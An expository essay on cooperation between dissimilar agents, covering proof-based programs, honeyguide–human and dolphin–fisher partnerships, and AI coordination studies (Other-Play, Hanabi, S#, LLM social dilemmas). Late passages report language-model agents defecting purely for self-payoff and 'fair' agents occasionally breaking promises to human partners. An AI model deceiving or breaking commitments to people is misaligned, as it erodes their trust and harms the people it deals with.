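Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as its logic is sound, because it cooperates only after proving that the other side will.

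Another approach is to run the other program and copy what it does. Two programs that did only this would simulate each other without end. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes a version that cooperates outright with a small probability, say one in ten, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies it. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations lasts ten steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates outright, and each earlier one copies the one it simulated. A player who submitted a program that always defects would get 5 one time in ten and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.4 instead of 3.

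Oesterheld proved that this program, FairBot and two other proof-based programs all cooperate with one another, given suitable settings, although they work quite differently. The program that checks for copies cooperates with none of them. Simulation is harder in larger groups. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that if a program has to simulate two other players, each simulation may start two more. If each has a one-in-ten chance of stopping instead, it starts 1.8 more on average, so the number grows exponentially.

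Agents can sometimes cooperate without seeing each other's code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each agent sees only a number showing how much the two sides' policies differ. Suppose each player chooses a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the number is at or below that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. A player who lowers theirs to 0.9 defects 20 percent of the time and gains 0.2 on average, but loses 0.3 because the other side now defects 10 percent of the time, for a net loss of 0.1. Learning to cooperate this way is harder. Agents that started from random policies generally learned to defect, and found partly cooperative equilibria only after training to cooperate with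 copies of themselves.

Strategies written in ordinary language can work in a similar way. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), a language model read two such strategies and decided whether the first would share a sum with the second or keep it all. Of the nine strategies, all seven that depended on the other's text kept everything when they faced the purely selfish one, which finished last. A language model can recognise a cooperative strategy in any wording, but it sometimes misreads one. With a sum of 60 units, a strategy loses about five times as much when it misses a share because of a misreading as when it shares once unnecessarily.

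Code can also be misread. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave twelve language models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right 88 percent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84 percent when every name in the code was scrambled.

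In all these cases, the agents are alike in how they decide, but they don't have to want the same things. One FairBot could be playing for honey and another for wax. FairBot also contains no account of what its opponent wants or believes, so its understanding of the opponent is purely predictive.

Predicting the other player's move isn't enough to produce cooperation, though. A player who was certain the other would cooperate, and could still choose freely, would do better to defect. The programs cooperate because each one's choice depends on what the other will do, and because neither player can swap programs after the other has read the code.

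### What each kind of understanding is for

Prediction is enough for many dealings between very different agents. The laptop only has to send the messages that produce the right dots, and the merchants only have to know that offering cloth gets them gold. Interpretation becomes useful when past behavior is a poor guide to future behavior. It lets an agent distinguish an accident from a betrayal, or work out what a partner will do in a situation that is new to both of them. Even then, it is useful mostly because it improves predictions, as Dafoe and colleagues argued. The main exception is helping someone, since a friend who could predict everything the woman on the beach would do might still give her the wrong present.

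None of the cooperation described so far depends on knowing what it is like to be the other agent. Such knowledge can be a shortcut to predicting what a similar creature will do. A person who has been hungry has a good idea of what a hungry stranger will do for food. But judging a very different creature by one's own experience can mislead. A keeper might think a bat's enclosure is quiet because he can't hear the high-pitched whine of a lamp. He would learn more by watching which corner the bat avoids.

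Experience might matter more when someone has to weigh one creature's suffering against another's. Choices can show that a bat would go without moths to escape the noise, and what the keeper would give up to leave the lamp on. They don't show whose loss is greater, because the two sets of choices have no common scale. Nash designed his solution to work without one, but a keeper who wants to be fair to the bat, rather than bargain with it, can't avoid the comparison so easily. The keeper may have to make it without ever knowing what the noise is like for the bat.

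## How do species that cannot explain themselves to each other cooperate?

Many animals deal with other species by reacting to what they do, much as a keeper can find out what bothers a bat by watching where it goes. Their partnerships are good test cases for whether cooperation needs shared goals or mutual understanding, because ecologists can often count what each side gets, and neither side can make a promise or ask what the other meant.

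### Calling a honeyguide

Yao honey hunters in the Niassa Special Reserve, in northern Mozambique, call honeyguides with a trill followed by a grunt, "brrr-hm". In *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016) tested whether the sound affects the birds' behavior. They walked through the woodland playing either this call or a control sound of similar loudness, which was human speech or the call of another animal. A honeyguide guided them on about 33 percent of walks with the control sounds and 66 percent with the hunters' call. Their overall chance of being guided to a bees' nest was 17 percent with the control sounds and 54 percent with the call. Guided walks therefore led to a nest about half the time with the control sounds and about four fifths of the time with the call, which suggests that the call also helps to keep a bird's attention.

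In 17 of 20 hunts recorded for *To Bees or Not to Bees*, the bird switched from its usual chatter to a different call as it neared the bees. It falls silent when it arrives.

Hunters elsewhere use other sounds, such as the whistle of the Hadza in northern Tanzania. For *Culturally determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides*, Spottiswoode and Wood (2023) played Hadza and Yao calls in both Tanzania and Mozambique. Honeyguides in Tanzania were more than three times as likely to cooperate when they heard the Hadza whistle as when they heard the Yao call. Those in Mozambique were nearly twice as likely to respond to the Yao call as to the Hadza whistle. The signals therefore depend partly on local convention.

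### Freeloading birds and stingy people

Any honeyguide can eat the wax at an opened nest, so a bird could leave the guiding to others. Cram, Lloyd-Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Guides and cheats*, followed individually recognisable birds in Niassa to see how many do. In 180 encounters with 91 birds, the bird guided 38 percent of the time. In the rest, it approached without guiding or came to eat at a nest it had not led anyone to. Nine birds only guided, 47 only scrounged and 35 did both. The team saw each bird only about twice on average, so many of the apparent specialists may also do both.

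Guiding survives partly because the guide often eats first. After 23 guided hunts, the team set traps baited with wax, and the first bird they caught was the guide nine times, or 39 percent. From the local density of honeyguides, they made a rough estimate that about 24 birds would typically have heard the hunters. If all of those birds had been equally likely to arrive first, the guide would have done so only about 6 percent of the time. The guide may arrive first simply because it is already there, but it benefits either way. The first bird gets the clean white comb that honeyguides prefer, and latecomers may find that honey badgers or civets have taken the rest.

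People can cheat too. Yao hunters leave up to 1.5 kilograms of wax, but Hadza hunters and the Awer of Kenya leave very little. In some communities, hunters pretend not to have seen a nest, or choose not to open it, so that the bird stays hungry and shows them another. Four of the 77 hunters who worked with honeyguides in the Eswatini study had hidden wax from the bird, one to punish it for guiding badly. Yet *To Bees or Not to Bees* reports no evidence that honeyguides are less cooperative where people withhold wax. Cram and colleagues suggest that small rewards may even encourage guiding, because they leave less for birds that arrive late.

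### A mistaken theory of the bird

Many hunters believe that rewarding a honeyguide affects how it later treats them. In Eswatini, 61 of the 77 hunters expected an unrewarded bird to retaliate, usually by leading someone to a snake or another dangerous animal. In at least four honey-hunting cultures, researchers have recorded the belief that this is punishment. Yao hunters tend instead to see being led to a dangerous animal as a friendly warning. All 21 Yao hunters asked said they left wax so that the bird would keep showing them bees and warning them of danger.

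Honeyguides sometimes lead people to animals other than bees. In 2018, 4 of 108 guided hunts in Niassa ended at a puff adder, a black mamba, a python and a dead galago (a nocturnal primate). Each time, the bird went quiet on arrival, as it does at a bees' nest. The researchers saw nothing like this in about 350 other guided hunts between 2013 and 2024.

If honeyguides were punishing people, these trips should tend to follow unrewarded ones. The researchers tested this with 11 hunts, including these four, that each followed at least two others within 1.5 kilometres and seven days, so that the same bird could have been responsible. Before the four hunts that ended at other animals, people had harvested, and so left wax at, an average of 31 percent of the nests they were shown, compared with 57 percent before the seven that ended at bees. Punishment predicts a difference in this direction, but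 with so few hunts it could easily be chance (p = 0.32). The bird led the party to the python only five minutes after they had declined to open a nest, which looks like punishment, but the galago was dead and so no threat to anybody.

More general reasons also make punishment less likely. To gain from it, a bird would have to recognise the person who cheated it, meet that person again and change how they behaved. But each hunter ranges over more than 800 square kilometres and deals with many birds. The researchers think the bird probably remembers a place where it once came across an animal and mistakes that place for the site of a bees' nest. This is plausible, but nobody has tested a honeyguide's memory in this way.

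If they are right, people have cooperated with honeyguides for generations while misreading their motives. The mistake may even help, because hunters who fear snakes leave more wax, which can feed more honeyguides. Two hunters in Eswatini suspected that adults tell boys the story to frighten them into always rewarding the bird. Hunters can still find honey because they correctly predict that a chattering honeyguide will usually lead them to bees.

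### Dolphins and net fishers

At Laguna, in southern Brazil, fishers stand in the shallows with nets and wait for bottlenose dolphins to drive schools of mullet towards them. The water is too murky for the fishers to see the fish, so they throw their nets when a dolphin makes a particular movement, such as slapping the surface with its head or tail.

In *Foraging synchrony drives resilience in human–dolphin mutualism*, Cantor, Farine and Daura-Jorge (2023) closely tracked both fishers and dolphins. Fishers caught more with the dolphins' help, but only if they cast their nets in time with the dolphins' cues. After giving a cue close to the nets, dolphins dived for longer and adjusted their echolocation to match the time a net takes to sink and close, only when the fishers had responded correctly.

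The benefit to the dolphins is harder to establish. *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation* called the evidence inconclusive in 2022, because researchers could not follow dolphins through the murky water. The usual hypothesis is that a falling net breaks up the school and makes the mullet easier to catch. The changes in diving and echolocation support this, but they don't show how many fish a dolphin eats. There is better evidence of a long-term benefit. Cantor and colleagues found that cooperative dolphins had a survival advantage of about 13 percent, because they spent less time near other fisheries whose nets can trap and kill them. The dolphins can gain this advantage even if neither they nor the fishers intend it.

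The partnership needs little enforcement, because a fisher who ignores the cue gains nothing from the dolphin's work, and a dolphin that gave false cues would lose whatever help the nets provide. A shortage of fish is a greater danger. As mullet decline, fishers catch less and dolphins spend more time around the kinds of nets that kill them. Cantor and colleagues' simulations predict that the cooperation will eventually disappear unless fishers change their behaviour. *Worlds that collide* (Meaux, Brown and colleagues, 2025) adds that fishers cooperate less with dolphins when economic conditions push them towards methods with higher yields. Three of the seven dolphin populations known to have fished with people in this way no longer do.

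### Octopuses that punch fish

The day octopus usually lives alone, but it sometimes hunts with several species of fish at once. The octopus can reach prey hidden in crevices, and the fish can search the reef faster. *Multidimensional social influence drives leadership and composition-dependent success in octopus–fish hunting groups* (Sampaio, Sridhar and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs each animal's path in three dimensions from footage of 13 of these hunts in the Red Sea. It then examines the animals in pairs. If one moved off and the other followed, the first had "pulled" the second. If the second stayed put and the first came back, the second had "anchored" the first.

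Goatfish, especially the blue form of the goldsaddle goatfish, did most of the pulling, and the octopus did most of the anchoring. In effect, the goatfish explored and suggested directions, while the octopus decided whether and when the group moved. The octopus had the most influence when pulling and anchoring were counted together, although it started far fewer successful moves than the goatfish.

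The blacktip grouper, which ambushes its prey, contributed less. It seldom started a move, and groups without it covered more ground. Octopuses sometimes drive a fish away by punching it with one arm, and blacktips received most of the punches. Octopuses punched less when blue goatfish were present and when the group was covering more ground. Sampaio and colleagues interpret the punches as a way to control partners that contribute little. Their footage is consistent with this, but they did not show that a grouper contributes more after being punched, so the octopus may only be getting rid of a fish that benefits from the group without helping it.

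Earlier studies had shown that the fish benefit because the octopus flushes out prey they can't reach, but the benefit to the octopus was less clear. Since the researchers couldn't see what it ate, they measured how often, and for how long, it spread the web between its arms over a rock or coral to trap prey. In an experiment, octopuses kept their webs over baited structures longer than over empty ones, so covering a spot for longer probably means that the octopus has found food.

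| How the octopus hunted | Covers per 100 seconds | Average length of a cover |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 7.6 | 4.6 seconds |
| With blacktip groupers | 4.7 | 7.4 seconds |
| With blue goatfish | 2.4 | 13.8 seconds |

Multiplying the two columns shows that the octopus spent about a third of its time covering something in all three cases. With goatfish, it spent that time on fewer and apparently better places. The difference between hunting alone and hunting with blacktips could be due to chance. The researchers did not choose which fish joined each hunt, so blue goatfish might have been more common where there was more to eat. But in the experiment, about 95 percent of the octopuses' covers were over structures that fish had already attacked, which suggests that octopuses use what the fish find.

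### Rewards without minds

Plants and root fungi trade without anything resembling a mind. The fungi grow into the roots and out through the soil, where they collect phosphorus and nitrogen for the plant. In return, the plant supplies them with carbon it takes from the air. A plant usually has several fungal partners, and a fungus usually has several plant partners, so either side could try to take without giving.

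Kiers and colleagues (2011) tested what prevents cheating between plants and the fungi on their roots in *Reciprocal rewards stabilize cooperation in the mycorrhizal symbiosis*. Plants with both better and worse fungal partners sent more carbon to the better ones. When the researchers varied how much carbon different roots supplied, the fungi delivered more phosphorus to the roots that supplied more. Each side rewarded the better supplier, so neither could exploit the other.

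Other experiments cast doubt on how general this is. In *Mycorrhizal networks: common goods of plants shared under unequal terms of trade*, Walder and colleagues (2012) grew flax and sorghum side by side, connected by a shared fungal network. Flax supplied little carbon but, with one of the fungi tested, received up to 94 percent of the nitrogen and phosphorus the network provided. Sorghum supplied a great deal of carbon and got little back. If the fungus had given more nutrients to the plant that supplied more carbon, sorghum should have received more than flax. Sorghum grew almost as well as it would have otherwise, so perhaps giving up the carbon did it little harm.

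### Why cheats don't take over

Some cooperation needs no protection from cheats, because each side would do its part anyway. *Facilitative interspecific interactions in marine vertebrates across scales* (Vontobel, Smout and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes behaviour that natural selection has shaped to benefit another species from by-product benefits, which an animal provides while pursuing its own ends. For example, seals that chase fish to the surface bring them within reach of seabirds. Suppose a seal uses 1 unit of energy in the chase and gains 3. It will chase the fish whether or not birds are overhead, and it would gain nothing by withholding the benefit from them.

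This helps explain why honeyguides keep working with people who leave them no reward. A hunter has to open the nest to get the honey, which can give the bird access to wax left in the tree. Any comb the hunter sets out for the bird adds to that.

When helping does use up the helper's resources, partner choice can protect cooperation. An agent that can compare several partners deals with those that offer the most, so a cheat loses partners. Bronstein and Sridhar describe the resulting exchanges as a "biological marketplace", in which each side gives what it has in excess for what it can't easily get. The plants and fungi that Kiers and colleagues studied behaved like traders in such a market. The hunters' special call may let honeyguides choose partners too, since someone who gives it is more likely to open a nest than someone out collecting firewood. Partner choice requires alternatives and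 some way of comparing them, but an agent doesn't need to know why one partner gives more than another.

Sanctions instead leave cheats worse off within an existing partnership. Suppose a fish saves 2 units of energy by not searching, but loses 6 if an octopus punches it. Freeloading then leaves the fish worse off on average if the chance of a punch is more than one in three. The punisher must also gain from punishing, or it would do better to leave that to others. An octopus can gain at once if the punch removes a fish that is slowing the hunt. A honeyguide that led a cheat to a snake would spend time and energy, but another bird would probably get the benefit.

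### Equal partners, unequal terms

Partners can cooperate on unequal terms even when they start out equal. *Spontaneous symmetry breaking of cooperation between species* (Hauert and Szabó, 2024) models two species in identical situations. Each individual either cooperates, giving up c to provide its partner with b, or defects, giving up nothing and providing nothing.

If individuals meet members of the other species at random, cooperation dies out however large the benefit b is. Cooperators and defectors of the same species receive the same help on average, but only the cooperators lose c by giving it, so they do worse than the defectors they compete with. The share x of cooperators in a species changes at the rate −c·x(1 − x), which does not depend on b.

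Hauert and Szabó then gave each individual a fixed place. Each species occupies its own square grid, and the two grids lie one above the other. An individual interacts with five members of the other species, the one directly opposite and that one's four neighbours, but competes with the four neighbours on its own grid. From time to time, it compares itself with one of them and copies that neighbour's strategy with probability

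1 / (1 + e^(−d/K))

Here d is how much higher the neighbour's payoff is, in units of b, and K is the amount of noise, which was 0.1 in the simulations. The chance of copying is 50 percent if the two payoffs are equal and about 73 percent if the neighbour's is higher by 0.1.

When individuals copy their neighbours, cooperators form clusters. A cluster that faces cooperators of the other species receives enough help to survive, provided that the ratio of the recipient's gain to the helper's loss is high enough.

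| Benefit divided by cost | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below about 44 | Cooperation dies out in both species |
| About 44 to 460 | Both species cooperate equally often |
| About 460 to 2,400 | One species cooperates more than the other |
| Above about 2,400 | Usually, one species ends up always cooperating and the other always defecting |

Surprisingly, the exchange between two species tends to become more unequal as cooperating requires less sacrifice. Hauert and Szabó trace this to a cycle. Mutual cooperation spreads into areas of mutual defection. Areas where one species exploits the other then spread into mutual cooperation, and mutual defection sometimes breaks out in those areas and starts the cycle again. Chance determines which species ends up giving more. If one species happens to have more cooperators, a spreading patch of mutual cooperation is more likely to meet defectors of the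 other species, which increases the imbalance.

The species that cooperates more can still benefit. Suppose b is 1, c is 0.001, species A cooperates 90 percent of the time, and species B cooperates 10 percent of the time. In an average interaction, A receives 0.1 and gives up 0.0009, while B receives 0.9 and gives up 0.0001. Both are better off than they would be alone, although B gains about nine times as much. A ends up worse off only if B almost entirely stops cooperating, as usually happens in the last row of the table.

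The model makes the extreme assumption that the benefit is hundreds of times larger than the cost, and it leaves out partner choice, sanctions and learning. It still shows that one partner can get much more than the other without being stronger or needing the exchange less.

### Did evolution do the work in advance?

Someone who thinks that cooperation depends on mutual understanding could reply that these species have evolved adaptations that take the place of understanding, and that two agents meeting for the first time have no such history. Plants and root fungi have had more than 400 million years to adapt to each other. Honeyguides may have been guiding our ancestors for roughly 1.5 million years, since early humans gained control of fire. Guiding is probably partly innate, because honeyguides lay their eggs in other birds' nests and so can't learn it from their parents.

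Regional differences in these partnerships help show how much of the cooperation comes from evolution. *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation* reports that honeyguides learn to respond to local human signals. The playback experiments in Tanzania and Mozambique are consistent with this, although they don't show how a young bird comes to prefer one call.

In Eswatini, the signals hunters use with honeyguides have changed within living memory. Some hunters whistle through a hollowed-out fruit, or through the plastic ball from a roll-on deodorant when they can't find the fruit. In the northeast, flutes made of plastic pipe have been replacing antelope horns and plant stems. About half of those who whistle while following a honeyguide use the same whistles with their livestock. Honeyguides can't have evolved to respond to plastic whistles in particular, but a plastic whistle may sound much like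 a fruit one. These reports also come from interviews, which don't measure how well the birds respond.

The dolphins are a better test because their partnership with the fishers at Laguna seems to be less than two centuries old, which is probably too short for them to have evolved a special response to nets. Dolphins learn to work with fishers from their mothers and companions, and some don't take part. The fishers learn from relatives or other fishers, and those who learn within the family are better at recognising individual dolphins and their cues.

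Evolution still equipped the dolphins well for this partnership. They eat the same fish that people want, can herd them, and learn readily from each other. They can also tell when they have caught something, which gives them the feedback that Goldreich and colleagues called sensing. So the objection is right that successful partners bring useful abilities with them, but they don't need to have evolved together. Newly met agents could have acquired similar abilities elsewhere, though they can't count on those abilities fitting together as well as a dolphin's herding and a fisher's net.

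A long evolutionary history may matter more for sustaining a partnership than for starting it. Cram and colleagues conclude that any honeyguide can probably guide, so the death of one bird makes little difference to the hunters. In Australia, by contrast, only a few orcas helped people hunt whales. That partnership lasted nearly a century and ended partly because one of the most cooperative orcas was accidentally killed, and partly because European settlers forced the Indigenous people involved to leave the area. Even with honeyguides, people have to learn their part, and Meaux and colleagues note that fewer do so where beekeeping has replaced honey hunting.

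## Do AI agents cooperate with partners unlike themselves?

Researchers have more control over artificial agents than over the dolphins and fishers at Laguna, whose history can't be rerun to see which of their abilities mattered. They can choose an agent's goals, how it learns and which partners it trains with, and then pair it with an unfamiliar partner.

An unfamiliar partner may share an agent's goal but have different habits, or it may have a different goal. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, imagine AI agents delivering medical aid after an earthquake on behalf of a charity, two governments and a logistics company. All four want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government puts its own citizens first, and the company wants to keep costs down. Even if they settled those differences,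 two agents might send their planes to the same small airstrip at the same time. Experiments can separate coordination problems like this from conflicts over goals by first giving the agents identical goals.

### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they earn its payoff, and otherwise they earn nothing. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9.

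Artificial agents often learn games through self-play, practising with copies of themselves. In a game where two agents score only if they pick the same lever, agents that practise together soon settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1, and then earn 1 every time. Which of the nine they settle on is a matter of chance, so an agent paired with a stranger that learned the same way matches it only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11.

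Strangers would do much better with the lever that pays 0.9, because it is the only one both can single out. Self-play never leads to it, since partners who practise together can always earn more. The urn learners playing the sexton and Paul Revere have the same weakness. If sextons were matched with Reveres from other pairs, half of the new pairs would have opposite codes and fail every night.

Other-Play shuffles the levers separately for each player before each practice game, so one player's third lever might be the other's seventh. An agent that always pulls its third lever now matches its partner only one time in nine, however long they practise. Both agents can still recognise the lever that gives a reward of 0.9, so they learn to pull that one.

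Let J(π₁, π₂) be the average score when the players use strategies π₁ and π₂. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), while Other-Play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, Other-Play favours the odd lever as long as it scores more than 1/9.

Hu and colleagues call the general problem zero-shot coordination, in which an agent must work from the first move with a partner it has never trained with. In the related problem of ad hoc teamwork, an agent learns about its teammates as they play, like a robot that joins an existing football team. Zero-shot coordination also assumes that the partner's designer has prepared it for unfamiliar partners. If the designer has not, Other-Play could do worse than self-play. For example, an agent that pulls the 0.9 lever earns nothing with a partner that has settled on a different lever.

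Even two agents trained with Other-Play can fail to coordinate. Suppose they must choose the same lever, and one lever pays 0.9 for certain while another pays 1.8 half the time. The two levers have the same average payoff but are not interchangeable, so shuffling interchangeable levers during training rules out neither, and different agents may settle on different ones. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proved in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that adding a tie-breaking rule solves this problem, but they also point out that zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

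### Strangers at cards

The card game Hanabi is a harder test. A team tries to play the cards of five colours in order, for a maximum of 25 points, and loses if it makes three mistakes. Players see everyone's cards except their own, so they rely on hints from each other. A hint can only point out the cards of one colour or one number, but regular partners often give it an extra meaning, such as "play your newest card".

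Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, then paired agents that had trained separately with the same method. Two of the methods also trained agents to predict whether their own cards were safe to play or discard.

| Training method | Average score with training partner | Average score with a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.0 | 2.5 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.1 | 17.7 |
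| Other-Play | 23.9 | 15.3 |
| Other-Play with card prediction | 24.1 | 22.1 |

A shared goal of scoring highly was not enough for agents trained by self-play alone to cooperate with partners they had not trained with. They scored almost nothing together, even though they had learned the same card game by the same method and differed only in their random starting numbers and sometimes slightly in their networks. In one pair, an agent hinted at a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card in the partner's hand, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second.

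For Hanabi, Other-Play shuffles the colour names separately for each player, so no single colour can acquire a private meaning. But a code that treats all colours alike can survive the shuffling. One agent trained this way used every colour hint to mean "play the fifth card", which confused partners that used colour hints differently.

Twenty members of a board-game club also each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. A game ended if the team made three mistakes, which happened in 45 percent of games with the Other-Play agent and 85 percent with the self-play agent. The experiment was small, but the Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

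Another early approach was to study the partner in advance. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues used recordings of people playing the cooking game Overcooked to build a model of a human partner, and trained an agent to work with the model. This can work when recordings exist, but two agents meeting for the first time have no recordings of each other.

Language models now play Hanabi too. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), all-Grok 3 Mini teams averaged 14.9 points and all-o4-mini teams averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and one to four o4-minis tended to score in between. These models played much worse with copies of themselves than the self-play agents of 2020 did, but their scores fell far less with unfamiliar partners. This evidence covers only one pair of models, and newer models have since replaced both.

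### Machines that learn to deal with people

A partner with different goals may also exploit an agent's willingness to cooperate. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) looked for an algorithm that could cooperate without being exploited. They tested 25 existing algorithms on the 144 simplest games, played for 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds. Rules that do well in the prisoner's dilemma, such as a generous form of tit-for-tat, did poorly across the full set of games. Only S++ ranked first or second on all six measures of success at every game length.

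S++ has a collection of ready-made strategies and an aspiration level, which is the payoff per round that it considers achievable. It works as follows:

1. Set aside every strategy that could not pay at least the aspiration level.
2. Choose one of the remaining strategies and follow it for several rounds.
3. Move the aspiration level towards R, the average payoff in those rounds, and start again.

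The new aspiration level is w times the old one plus (1 − w) times R, where w is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. Suppose w is 0.8 and two copies of S++ play the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, each with an aspiration level of 4. Mutual cooperation gives each only 3, so both begin with strategies that try to take more than an equal share. If they end up punishing each other and get 1 per round, their aspiration levels fall to 3.4 and then 2.92. The 3 from mutual cooperation is now enough, so cooperative strategies qualify and the two can settle on them.

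The algorithm S++ did well with other algorithms but not with people. In four games, S++ and its human partners reached mutual cooperation in less than 30 percent of rounds. People also failed to cooperate consistently with each other.

Crandall and colleagues then gave the algorithm a fixed list of messages and called the new version S#. Before each round, it could announce a plan, make a threat or comment on what had happened. It also gave priority to strategies that fitted its partner's latest proposal. The messages were not binding and did not directly affect the payoffs. In the final study, 66 people played three games with S# or with each other, without being told whether their partner was a person or S#. Allowing messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both when people played with S# and when they played with each other.

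Two copies of S# did better still. Once they began cooperating, they rarely stopped, and they usually did what they had said they would do. Many people stopped cooperating even when it was working, which almost always left them worse off, and a sizable share broke promises. Crandall and colleagues estimate that pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if they had kept cooperating and kept their promises.

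S# cooperates without complex models of its partners or reasoning about what they think it thinks, as Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017) emphasise in a preprint of the paper. But both sides already understood the messages, so the experiment is evidence that a common language helps agents with different interests to cooperate. It doesn't show that they could have created one. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* notes that S# often fails to cooperate with people when it can't talk to them, although it does much better with machines that work the same way.

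The players in the final study also didn't know when they were dealing with a machine. People usually cooperate less when they know their partner is one. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents based on language models could prevent this drop in cooperation. The experiment had 1,152 participants, some of whom knew what kind of partner they had. In each of ten rounds, a participant met a new partner, exchanged two sets of messages and played a prisoner's dilemma. The researchers instructed some agents to help their human partner, some to pursue only their own payoff, and some to balance their own interest with the common interest while slightly favouring their own.

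Only the last group, which Wang and colleagues call fair agents, drew as much cooperation from people as other people did. Selfish agents drew the least. Helpful agents also fell short, by about half a standard deviation, even though they consistently cooperated and kept their promises. Their partners were divided over whether others would return the favour or take advantage of it. An agent that nearly adopted the human's goal as its own therefore drew less cooperation than one that kept some goals for itself.

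The fair agents occasionally broke promises, and across all the agents, human cooperation was highest when promise-breaking was occasional. This doesn't mean that breaking promises helped, because the fair agents differed in other ways. For example, they reached more agreements with their partners, and people expected others to cooperate with these agents.

### Two ideas of fairness

Agents can be willing to cooperate, fully informed about each other's interests, and still fail because they disagree about what is fair. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, demonstrate this with a simple game. Suppose two companies' agents must send their ships to the same port, either north or south. The payoffs are as follows, Row's first:

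| | Column goes north | Column goes south |
|---|---|---|
| **Row goes north** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row goes south** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A designer could choose north for the largest total, 5 against 4, or south to help the worse-off side as much as possible, since neither side gets less than 2 there. Under Nash's solution, the agents would choose the port by a coin toss that both can see. Row would then get 3 on average and Column 1.5, for a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either port alone.

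Now suppose Row's designer cares most about the worse-off side and Column's designer cares about the total. Row goes south, giving up 2 so that Column can gain 1, while Column goes north, giving up 1 so that Row can gain 2. As a result, both end up with nothing.

This disagreement arises when the available compromises are lopsided. If the payoffs were 3 and 2 at one port and 2 and 3 at the other, a fair coin toss would satisfy any impartial standard, provided both agents could see the result.

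Stastny and colleagues trained agents using methods that normally produce cooperation. One method has an agent follow a cooperative plan and punish a partner that departs from it. Agents trained separately usually cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a game of collecting coins. In two games where compromises favored one player over the other, the agents' scores fell slightly when they had the same standard of fairness and sharply when they had different ones. In one of these games, some agents treated partners that were following another reasonable standard as cheaters and punished them.

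A more flexible agent could switch between standards. Before punishing its partner, it checked whether the partner's behaviour fitted another standard it accepted, and if so, it chose again which standard to follow. In the lopsided coin game, where the best possible score is 1, two inflexible agents with different standards scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player held which standard. Pairs with at least one flexible agent scored between 0.69 and 0.95.

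But others can exploit flexibility. An agent that accepts either of two standards ends up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. Each designer therefore has a reason to build a stubborn agent and hope the other builds a flexible one. If both build stubborn agents that insist on different standards, the agents again fail to coordinate. Better information about payoffs wouldn't help, because the agents in these experiments already had it.

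### When language models meet each other

Many experiments with language models pair each model only with itself, so they can't show what happens when different agents meet. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), for example, covers 10,000 pairs of agents from five models, but both agents in each pair use the same model.

*CoopEval* (2026) tested recent models in every pairing. In social dilemmas with no added rules, all of them defected throughout, regardless of size or whether they reasoned at length before answering. Most of their explanations appealed at least partly to maximising their own payoff. The study then added mechanisms that, in theory, make cooperation worthwhile for a self-interested player. Some worked far better than others in groups of different models.

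Conflict of interest was enough to prevent cooperation in the plain games, since the models defected against everyone, not just unfamiliar partners. Mixed groups could cooperate under better rules, which also suggests that differences between the models were not the main obstacle. These results don't show that language models are selfish by nature. The fair and helpful agents that Wang and colleagues designed often cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma because their instructions gave them priorities other than self-interest.

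Differences between models mattered more in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), which used a collective-risk dilemma. In this kind of game, each member of a group decides how much to contribute to a common fund, and if the fund misses its target, everyone may lose what they kept. Each group contained two different models, and the number of seats held by each varied. On a scale from 0 to 100, some of the average results were:

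| Models in the group | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.20 | 95 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 91 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3-235B | 10 |

When GPT-5.6 Luna played only with copies of itself, the result was between 75 and 80, depending on the risk of loss. The result for mixed groups could be well above or well below that level, depending on the other model and its share of the seats. In groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, the result rose from 23 to 100 as Claude's seats increased from one to five. Changing the risk of loss from 10 to 90 percent usually had a much smaller effect.

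The 2024 Concordia contest used richer situations. Contestants designed agents without knowing what situations or partners the agents would face. In one setting, agents played friends with different favourite pubs who tried to agree on where to go, and sometimes a pub unexpectedly closed. In others, they played merchants haggling over fruit or workers deciding whether to strike. Some tests placed one copy of an agent among strangers, while others placed many copies of it with a few strangers.

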